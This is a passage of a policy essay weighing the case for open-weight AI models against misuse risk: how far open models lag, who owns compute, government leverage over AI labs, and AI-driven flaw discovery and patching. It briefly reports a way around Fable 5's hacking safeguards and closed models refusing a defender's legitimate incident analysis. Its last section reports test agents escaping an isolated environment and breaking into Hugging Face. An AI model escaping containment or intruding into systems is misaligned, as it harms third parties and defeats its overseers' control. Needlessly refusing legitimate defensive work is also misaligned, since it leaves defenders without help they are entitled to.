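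The simple version assumes that people use only models they have trained themselves. But hobbyists can get the ability without paying for the training if a model's weights are released or stolen. People who download a model still don't get the means to build its successor. Scott Alexander wrote an essay in 2015 opposing OpenAI's plan to share its work. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he explains that he had expected anyone with an open model to be able to act as a leading laboratory. He now thinks that people can use such a model but not improve on it, because training turned out to need so much computing power.

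Observers disagree about how much computing power it takes to stay near the frontier. Moonshot, a Chinese startup with roughly 300 employees, released its Kimi K3 model days after the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories lacked the computing power to reach the frontier. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind, who concluded that a small laboratory can cut the computing needed to make such a model "even if it can't afford to serve one." If she is right, a lead in running models at scale will last longer than a lead in making them.

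Pilz and colleagues give two conditions under which the leaders' advantage fails to protect anyone. One is a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leader in that field can barely improve and everyone else catches up. Some harmful tasks probably have ceilings too. Once a model can reliably break into a certain system, a better model has no advantage at that task. Pilz and colleagues think leaders could still defend themselves at the ceiling by running more copies of their models, or faster ones, which would take more inference compute.

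The other condition is a field where attack is easier than defense. A very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. If models in such a field also reach their maximum capability, the defender has a harder task than the attacker and no better model to do it with.

In biology, it is less certain that large companies will even discover new abilities first. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3. A small group could build a specialized tool of that size before any large company had encountered the same ability. Large companies can also overlook what their own models can do. Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous abilities may become apparent only after a model is widely available, which would leave the leader no time to prepare.

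### How long the lead lasts

Publicly available closed models are now about three months ahead of the strongest open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of many tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months for the early part of the year.

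Public test scores probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months when the test questions are public and eight to ten months when they are private. A likely reason is that published questions end up in training data. Zvi, in *On Kimi K3* (2026), also suspected that Kimi K3 did better on benchmarks than it would in practice, and noted that its scores came from runs at maximum effort, which use many more tokens than closed models typically do. The extra tokens add to the cost of running Kimi K3, which averaged $0.94 per task in one set of tests, close to $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

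Newer models and more computing power can partly substitute for each other, for attackers as well as for police and armies. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 5.7 months, a model six months behind can complete tasks about half as long. On Lyptus' figures, someone could make up that difference with fewer than three times the tokens, assuming that open models gain as much from extra tokens. Extra tokens don't help if the older model can't do a necessary step at all, as seems to have happened to GLM-5.2 on AISI's simulated network.

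Open models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026) put the lag at six to seven months in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open model was then GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which scored 160 on an index of hacking ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Two closed models from April had scored 162 and 165, and the best closed models in October scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. In July, AISI had found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI said this result did not predict whether future open models would match the two closed models from April, which had made some of the largest jumps it had seen. Three months later, GLM-5.3 still hadn't quite matched them. When GLM-5.2 was released,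 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it probably the best open model at hacking, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability. Zvi remarked that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier open models, but that "the months are denser now." When models improve faster, a three-month lead gives a defender a larger advantage in ability but no more time to use it.

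Not everyone who downloads a model can run it well. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026), citing a Mozilla study, reports that Mozilla's setup for Kimi K3 needs 64 or more specialized chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top one on a common index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A criminal who wants the strongest open model has to own a lot of hardware or rent it from a company that might notice what he is doing. At home he has to accept a weaker model, but he won't wait very long for a better one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

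All of these figures count from the day a closed model becomes public. Laboratories have stronger models that they have not released, so their own lead is longer. Google, for example, gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners about two weeks before the public got it. A government benefits from this longer lead only if it has early access.

### The falling price of an old capability

Once a model with a given ability is widely available, the number of people who can use that ability depends on the cost of running the model. *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two.

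The cost of achieving a given AI benchmark score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that this cost initially falls at a rate of 75-fold per year, but at only 4.7-fold per year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors arrive. At the early rate, a $10,000 task would cost about $1,200 after six months. Around that time, an open-weight model might be able to do the task without any company watching. These figures are only a rough guide to the cost of an attack, since none of the five benchmarks tests hacking and a real attack involves many expenses besides AI.

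In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok uses the same data to argue that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because frontier models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. That is right for a defender in a contest of relative strength, because after two years the government can run the same task 169 times for its $10,000. But if an attack needs only one successful run, the drop in price to $59 matters more, because thousands of people who could never have spent $10,000 can now try it. The government's 169 runs help only if they stop those attempts.

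### What defenders have to finish in time

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders have to discover what the new model can do, build a countermeasure, and install it wherever an attack might come. If an open model catches up after six months and this work takes four, the defense is ready before the ability spreads. If the work takes eighteen months, attackers have the ability for a year before the defense is in place. At the 1% monthly chance of catastrophe assumed earlier, the risk over that year is 11%, compared with 17% over the full eighteen months if there had been no lead.

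Defenders also can't carry lead time over from one ability to the next, because new abilities keep appearing and each needs its own countermeasure. If defenders get each ability six months before attackers do, but need eighteen months to develop a countermeasure, there is always some ability that attackers have had for nearly a year and defenders can't yet stop.

Software companies can sometimes write a repair within days, but users still have to receive it. Ament and colleagues tested attacks on Firefox that were built from repairs its developers had published but not yet delivered. The open-weight model worked backward from each repair to the flaw, so the attacker did not need to be as capable as the person or model that first found it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) cites Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts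 open models, who says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, the head of the AI safety organization SaferAI, calls that overstated and points out that an extortion gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Even if Delangue is right about the system, a hospital has to install it before it offers any protection.

A laboratory may be able to design a vaccine quickly with AI, but a better model won't necessarily shorten the time it takes to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to hundreds of millions of people. A six-month warning that some AI ability could help make a virus is also much less useful than a sample of the virus, because defenders don't know which virus to prepare for.

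Legislatures often take more than six months to pass a law, and Alexander doubts that they will start early. He expects governments to ignore the misuse of open models until the first serious incident and then react very strongly. He thinks this delay is probably tolerable, because AI will make terrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should come before a huge one. If their effectiveness doubled every six months, going from twofold to a thousandfold would take about four and a half years. But Alexander concedes that biological attacks are so rare that nobody may attempt one during that period. In that case, the first attack to alarm a legislature could come from someone with a far more capable model.

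## Whether governments hold the lead in AI

The defenders in Zuckerberg's argument are mostly police and armies, but companies have the most computing power and the best models. A government may still be far ahead of any criminal, but much of that lead comes from chips, models and engineers outside the government, so it matters whether the government can use them when it needs to.

### Who owns the computers

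Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Governments probably own only a small part of the rest, since much of it belongs to smaller cloud companies and to firms in China. In 2025, about 15% of AI sales by Nvidia, the leading chip designer, went to "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States support in their national interest. Epoch AI found that companies seem to own most of the chips even in those projects.

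Governments were in a stronger position a few years ago. Private owners had 40% of AI computing capacity in 2019 and 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI's separate data on computing clusters. Public capacity grew 1.8-fold a year, while private capacity grew 2.7-fold. If both rates held for another two years, the public share would fall from 20% to about 10%. The public share also includes universities and national laboratories, so police and armies own only part of it.

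Governments can use more AI chips than they own because they can rent them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they run on, yet they have some of the best models in the world. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so an intelligence agency could rent on a large scale without showing up in the figures. In September Epoch AI began to estimate who uses the chips, but its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers only five leading AI developers. Secret government purchases may also be missing, since the ownership estimates rely heavily on company disclosures, analysts and press reports.

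Zuckerberg's premise can still hold, because he compares the state with criminals, not with Google. A government that spends a billion dollars on computing will outspend nearly any gang. But both may well rent their computing from the same few companies, in which case it matters whom those companies are willing to serve.

### A spy agency and a small-town police force

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes for the United States, is the strongest candidate for a government body with its own lead in AI. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, describes it as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to *red-team* the top models, which means deliberately attacking or misusing them to find out what harm they could do. Tens of thousands of people work at its Maryland headquarters, and some of their best tools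 are highly classified.

The Bureau of Justice Statistics counted more than 12,000 local police departments in the United States in 2013, and about half of them had fewer than ten officers. A department of that size can't employ an AI specialist, so it buys what vendors sell, such as Axon's Draft One, which drafts police reports from body-camera audio. Draft One saves typing, but it doesn't help much against a fraudster who runs a good open-weight model at home. Many fraud victims will take their complaint to a small department first, and the federal agencies that could do more have time for only some of the cases.

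Governments have also been slow to adopt AI that they could buy. In 2025 the research organization Forethought argued that the US federal government was falling behind private companies in adopting AI. It warned that if this "AI adoption gap" kept growing, the government would be unable to respond to dangers that AI creates.

The armed forces have moved faster. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a service that offered Google's Gemini to about three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors. These numbers measure access, which is easier to provide than expertise. An officer can write memos faster with a chatbot, but finding the flaws in a power company's software takes specialists who know what to do with the results. Still, the Pentagon's fast adoption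 is evidence that not every part of a government lags, although it also made the Pentagon depend on its suppliers.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding the mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a public statement in late February that the law had not caught up with what AI can do in surveillance, and that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out.

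According to Amodei, officials threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers who might endanger military systems. He said they also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put defense orders first. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first treated the company as a danger and the second treated its product as indispensable.

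The government was still defending its choice of label for Anthropic in federal court in the summer, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI signed its own contract to supply AI for classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic.

So a company could refuse the most powerful military in the world, though refusing hurt the company. The Pentagon had no comparable model of its own, but it found another supplier almost at once. One company's limits bind an army only while competitors insist on the same limits or the army can't do without that company's model. An army could avoid even these limits by using an open-weight model, though it would be some months behind the best.

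### Access before release

A government can buy AI, but it can also use the law to gain access to it or control its use. A court can order a company to hand over records about a suspect, and export rules let officials decide which foreigners may use an American product. The events of June 2026 showed how much control the US government could gain through the law over models it had neither built nor paid for.

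In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs agencies to build a secret test of models' hacking ability and has the director of the NSA decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government would help to choose. Those partners may get the model well before the public does.

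The order also tells the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. This could bring federal resources to weaker institutions that attackers target, but it concerns computer security and won't help a small police force with investigations.

Taking part was voluntary. The order bars using its provisions on frontier models to create a mandatory license. Just Security, a law journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one without an existing statute or a new law from Congress. But export control statutes already existed, and the government used them ten days later.

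On 12 June the US government directed Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5. This included foreigners inside the United States, among them Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that keep Fable 5 from helping with some hacking tasks. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig said it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls like this.

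The government sent the order as a letter and never published it. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* found no record of the episode in the Federal Register, where the government prints its rules. A second letter on 26 June made an exception for certain trusted partners. On 30 June the Commerce Department dropped the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back the next day with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions.

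Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. The company called this the best way to work with the administration toward wider access, but RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes it as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration approved a general release on 8 July.

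### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that the government's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did, because a company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's product will treat the next request as an order. The Center is a liberal think tank, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post that called the testing program a "de facto involuntary licensing" regime.

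The evidence that governments hold the lead in AI is strong but not conclusive. OpenAI agreed to the government's request, so nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused. Anthropic's shutdown lasted 19 days and ended in a negotiated settlement. VandeHei has since reported that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. If that is right, companies already need the government's consent in practice, regardless of the 2 June order's provisions on licenses.

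Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but objects that officials can act in secret and without rules. The administration finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers or whether participating developers may share a model with foreign governments. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, also accepts that a security review before release is reasonable. She points out that export rules for encryption have long had public thresholds, such as key length in bits, while the government has kept its assessment methods secret. She proposes the same arrangement for AI.

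Secrecy also makes it hard to tell what the government is using this power for. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, in the newsletter Transformer, suggests that officials were not seriously frightened of Fable 5 and were continuing the quarrel over military uses. Outsiders cannot check this because even Anthropic's letter did not give specific details of the security concern.

This power worked because Anthropic ran both models on computers it controlled and could switch them off. While Fable 5 was unavailable, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights, and the Commerce Department could not have withdrawn that model from people who had downloaded it. The same limit matters for Zuckerberg's plan. The government could try to stop Meta from releasing an open-weight model, but it could not recall the model afterward. Legal authority over AI companies is a large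 part of the American government's advantage, and that part shrinks with each powerful model that people can run themselves.

### Unfinished models for the government

Zuckerberg wrote his essay two months after these events, and he proposes a different arrangement. He wants the leading laboratories to give the government technical staff and *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training, so that it can start to find and repair flaws before training ends. The public release would then go ahead on time. He writes that even a month's delay could add significant risk to American leadership, and he prefers close cooperation to "a rigid process and review timeline". He allows for more time when American laboratories are further ahead, and for "some period of advantage" in which the government has a new system first.

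If a laboratory handed over a checkpoint three months before release, the plan would give defenders more time to work with it than the June order, which allows 30 days or less. The plan also avoids the worst feature of the June shutdown, which was that ordinary customers lost a tool that some of them were using for defense.

But a checkpoint is an unfinished model. Developers add much of a model's skill at long tasks in the last stages of training, so an early checkpoint may miss flaws that the released model will find within minutes. The government would have to repeat its tests on each new checkpoint. Each copy that leaves the laboratory also gives foreign spies another chance to steal the model, and a late checkpoint might need little more work.

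The staff are a weak point as well. Zuckerberg imagines "an army of capable engineers", but they would be the companies' employees. An agency without experts of its own would depend on them to judge how dangerous their employer's model is. And if the agency became alarmed, the proposal gives it no clear right to postpone the release. For an open-weight model, that is the difference between a warning and a safeguard. (Early access for officials has dangers of its own, which concern the restraint of governments more than their strength.)

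### Who found the weaknesses in encryption

If any government agency were ahead of the AI companies, it would probably be the NSA, in the mathematics relevant to codes. Events in late 2026 raised doubts about whether the NSA leads even there.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes how researchers used an early version of Mythos to weaken HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and to find a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected a system in use.

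On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They withheld the details, but said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's newer standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had already confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

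Two days before the statement, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. VandeHei's sources also describe a request to pause, and add that Google had made similar but lesser progress. It is unclear whether all the companies complied. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause and argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Gulf News' *OpenAI and Anthropic uncover encryption flaws* took this as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing.

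The NSA may have known as much as the companies, since intelligence agencies keep such discoveries to themselves. British government cryptographers worked out public-key encryption, the basis of secure online payment, in the early 1970s, but their agency kept it secret until 1997, long after academics had found it independently. According to the Times report, as summarized in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA has also spent recent months running its own AI-driven tests of cryptographic standards. Nobody outside the agency knows what it found.

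The episode does show that the NSA no longer controls when such knowledge appears. VandeHei writes that the companies' progress "spooked" the agency and led it to warn the public sooner than the companies had expected. He also reports that the companies have not broken the encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. They already have access to that power, and the agency asked them not to use it. One of its fears was that China might steal the work from the companies, which are responsible for their own security.

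### What belongs to the state and what it borrows

The NSA and its closest counterparts abroad have their own advantages: intercepted messages, secret techniques and people who can test a frontier model. Armies have far better weapons than any AI company. Even a ten-person police department can arrest someone or ask a judge for a search warrant, which Google can't do. No supplier can withdraw these advantages.

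For computing power and models, however, nearly every part of the American state relies on private companies, and gets access by contract, request or legal pressure. That may be good enough in a slow-moving conflict. The government can find a new supplier or threaten an old one, as it did in February, and companies have strong reasons to help against terrorists. In an emergency that lasts for hours, an agency would need to have arranged access and trained its people beforehand.

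Outside the United States, most governments have less to bargain with. At a summit lunch in June with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron of France warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. A French police force that relies on a closed American model can lose access to it through a letter from the US government. It can avoid that risk by running an open-weight model, most likely a Chinese one, but the people it is investigating can run the same model. Its only lead in AI is then computing power, and police in a poor country may not have that lead either.

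## Cyberattack and cyberdefense

Computer security is the best-measured test of Zuckerberg's claim, because companies and governments publish how many software flaws are found, how many are fixed and how many attackers exploit. It is also the field where he is most confident that everyone becomes safer once everyone has the same tools.

### How wide access could make software safer

If everyone has the same AI, a program's developers can find and fix the flaws that attackers would find. Meta's essay argues that open-source software became more secure because more people could look for flaws and users could easily upgrade. Zuckerberg expects AI to eventually make most of the world's code "verifiably secure".

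Verifying a program means proving, with a computer checking every step, that it meets its specification for every possible input. If a program is proven never to write outside its own memory, no attacker can make it do so, however good his AI is. But the proof covers only the requirements in the specification. A program can follow an encryption standard perfectly and still be unsafe if the standard is weak, which is a current concern after the AI companies' discoveries in cryptography.

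Many attackers also get in without exploiting a software flaw. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that 31% of the data breaches in Verizon's yearly study began with an exploited software flaw. That was the most common way in, but most breaches began another way, such as with a stolen password, and perfect code would not have prevented those.

Strong evidence shows that AI helps large software makers find their own flaws. Google fixed 433 flaws in one Chrome update in July 2026, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Google's own staff found 401 of the 433. Oracle's July fixes rose from 309 to 1,449. Mozilla used Anthropic's models to find and fix 271 bugs for one release of Firefox.

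Mozilla's case is good evidence for giving defenders powerful AI, but it doesn't show that everyone needs the same tools, because a developer can give defenders a model without releasing it to the public. One of the models Mozilla used was an early version of Mythos, which the public couldn't use. Mozilla got it through Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic has given selected companies and open-source projects access since April so that they can repair important software before attackers have similar models.

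### From discovery to installation

One of the flaws Mythos found was in wolfSSL, a free library of encryption code that runs on billions of devices. The model also built a working attack that forged security certificates, which would have let someone convincingly fake a bank's website. The developers have since repaired the flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Protecting users from a flaw like this takes several steps, and AI has sped up some of them much more than others.

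AI can now search for flaws quickly and cheaply, but it also reports some that aren't real or don't matter, so people have to check. Anthropic sends many of its findings to six outside security firms, which reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. Anthropic (2026) calls this human review the "rate limiting step", and the company has confirmed flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report.

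The report then goes privately to the *maintainers*, the people who look after the program. They have to write a patch, which is a repair that users can install, and make sure it doesn't break anything. For open-source software, the maintainers may be a few volunteers. According to Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*, the finder by convention publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner.

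Installation is the hardest step to speed up. wolfSSL is built into other companies' products, so each manufacturer has to add the repaired version to its own product and get that to customers. Companies that run thousands of computers usually test updates before installing them, because updates can cause new problems. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws* notes that Microsoft had to send out an emergency patch in September because its regular updates had broken things.

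An attacker can skip nearly all of this. He needs no one's approval, and if his attack crashes half the computers he tries it on, he still gets into the rest. The patch even helps him attack people who haven't installed it, because it shows where the flaw was, as in Ament and colleagues' attacks on Firefox. Google's analysts think hackers may find it more efficient to use AI on patches and announcements than to look for unknown flaws, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*.

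In Verizon's data, the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43 in a year. Much of that data probably predates Mythos, so the slowdown began without it. Attackers, meanwhile, got faster. Garrity (2026) found in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that the median time between a flaw's publication and its known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws.

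A typical patch still arrives before a typical attack, but there are many exceptions. Attackers had used about 116 of the 495 flaws in Garrity's count (23%) on or before the day the flaws were published. Recorded Future, another security company, puts the average time to exploitation at 24 hours, down from 72. Recorded Future must be measuring something different from VulnCheck, but both companies' figures are falling.

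For some products there is no patch to wait for. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in a controller that runs supermarket refrigeration, and one of its decoy systems recorded the first attempt to use them 1 hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the US government's database. The manufacturer had stopped issuing repairs for the device in March. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that investigators found controllers of the same make among the equipment compromised when saboteurs attacked the refrigeration of some 700 French supermarkets. France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. (The attempts on the decoys came from unrelated opportunists.)

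### What the 2026 figures measure

Newly reported flaws get a number in a public catalog called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives two counts for 2026 so far: 100,222 by VulnCheck on 13 November and 97,664 by the tracker CVE.ICU the next morning. CVE.ICU counted 48,150 for all of 2025. In June, FIRST, an association of security response teams, still expected about 66,000 for 2026. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the new entries to AI.

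These numbers measure how many flaws people found and recorded, which depends on how hard they looked, so they don't show that software got worse. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) adds that some of the rise comes from organizations entering old flaws that nobody had cataloged. The catalog also misses flaws in the throwaway programs that AI assistants now write on demand.

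VulnCheck has evidence that attackers used about 1.4% of the flaws. That share has stayed steady this year while the total has grown rapidly, so the number of exploited flaws is growing rapidly too. In July this didn't seem to be happening. Garrity's count of 495 exploited flaws for the first half of the year was only 10% higher than the count for the previous six months, while new CVE entries had risen by 45%. By mid-November VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its list for the year. If the two counts are comparable, the pace rose from about 83 a month in the first half of the year to more than 190 a month since then. They may not be, because VulnCheck sometimes learns late of attacks that happened earlier.

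Other trackers use stricter criteria and get much smaller numbers. Google's analysts counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, against 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. The US government's list of exploited flaws had shown no increase by July. Dustin Childs of the security firm Trend Micro said then that the numbers didn't support the predictions of doom.

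Exploitation has probably risen since, though not as fast as discovery. None of these lists measures harm, because a flaw counts once whether attackers used it against one company or ten thousand. They also leave out flaws that attackers have found with AI and are using undetected.

The number of flaws Microsoft repairs has grown even faster than the catalog. In October it fixed 1,413, more than the 1,273 reported for the whole of 2025, according to Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total* (2026). Attackers were already using only one of them. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) puts the year's total above 4,000, 26 of which were on the government's list of exploited flaws. These counts show that a rich company can repair flaws by the thousand, but not how many flaws remain or how many customers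 have installed the repairs.

Customers' work may grow less than the number of flaws. A home user installs one Windows update whether it fixes 100 flaws or 1,400. FIRST expects the workload to roughly double for teams that maintain code but to stay steady for teams that patch running systems, because patching work depends mainly on how many different products a team uses and how many flaws are urgent.

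Repair lags most visibly in open-source software. In its November update, Anthropic listed 37,966 possible flaws that its models had found in open-source programs over the past year. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, some without outside review, to the maintainers of 680 projects, and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses a lower figure for repairs, 217. It comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which tracks individual findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives the breakdown:

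| Status in Anthropic's ledger, 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, even if they never answered the report. Only 217 of those are labeled "fixed" in the ledger. On the broader count, maintainers have repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and on the narrower one about 4%.

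Both percentages make the project look slower than it is. Nearly two thirds of the ledger's entries appeared after 8 September, so many maintainers had had less than two months to respond. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed in their own products. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck has a product to sell, although he thinks the burden on maintainers is real.

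The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have had particular trouble with false alarms. They have published 34 reports from Anthropic, of which they rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to decide on nine. For a small project, each false alarm takes hours that could have gone into a repair. Cornelißen's own, much smaller scanning project checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported. This suggests that, at least for now, the shortage is of people who can check findings, and more searching won't relieve it.

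VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 cataloged flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger had been exaggerated. But a defender found these flaws and reported them privately. Attackers don't request CVE numbers for the flaws they find, so the figure is weak evidence of what they could do with the same model.

### Organizations that can't keep up

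Zuckerberg's strongest point about cybersecurity is that wide access helps small systems that no large company will look after. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is much less hopeful about the organizations that run such systems. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year. Most of these businesses escape harm despite these gaps because skilled attackers are scarce and have better targets.

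AI threatens this protection by making attacks cheaper. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that attacking a small clinic takes $5,000 worth of a hacker's time and has a 10% chance of bringing in a $20,000 ransom. The expected return is only $2,000, so a gang that wants money leaves the clinic alone. If AI cuts the cost to $500 and the odds and ransom stay the same, the attack becomes profitable.

The clinic could also use a cheap AI model to find its missing updates, but organizations often fail to fix flaws they've been warned about. In March 2017 the Department of Homeland Security warned Equifax, an American credit agency, about a serious flaw in software it used. Its staff patched most of their systems within days but missed one old application. Two months later hackers got in through that application and took the records of about 148 million people. Equifax didn't notice the break-in for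 76 days. Years earlier, an internal audit had recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of systems, but management hadn't acted on it.

An AI agent with access to all of Equifax's systems might well have found the forgotten application. But a company has to give the agent that access and let it change systems the business depends on, and managers who ignore their auditors may do neither. A hospital may run equipment that it can't update without the manufacturer's help. Open weights don't remove these obstacles. A small organization may gain more by moving its email and records to a large provider that installs patches itself. This makes the organization safer, but also more dependent on the few big companies whose power Zuckerberg wants to balance.

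Hospitals and small towns also don't suffer all the harm that their weak security causes. When criminals steal patients' records, much of the damage falls on the patients. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* therefore predicts that many organizations will invest in security only after an attack has hurt them.

### The Hugging Face incident

Zuckerberg cites a recent case as evidence for open models. In July 2026, autonomous agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records of an attack look much like the preparations for one. It then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).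 Running the model locally also kept passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

This case is a good argument for letting defenders have models that don't refuse them. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models at hacking, but it was good enough for the job. Zuckerberg says a company used open models "to patch vulnerabilities", while Hugging Face says it used the model to work out what the intruder had done, which is a different task that happens after the defense has failed.

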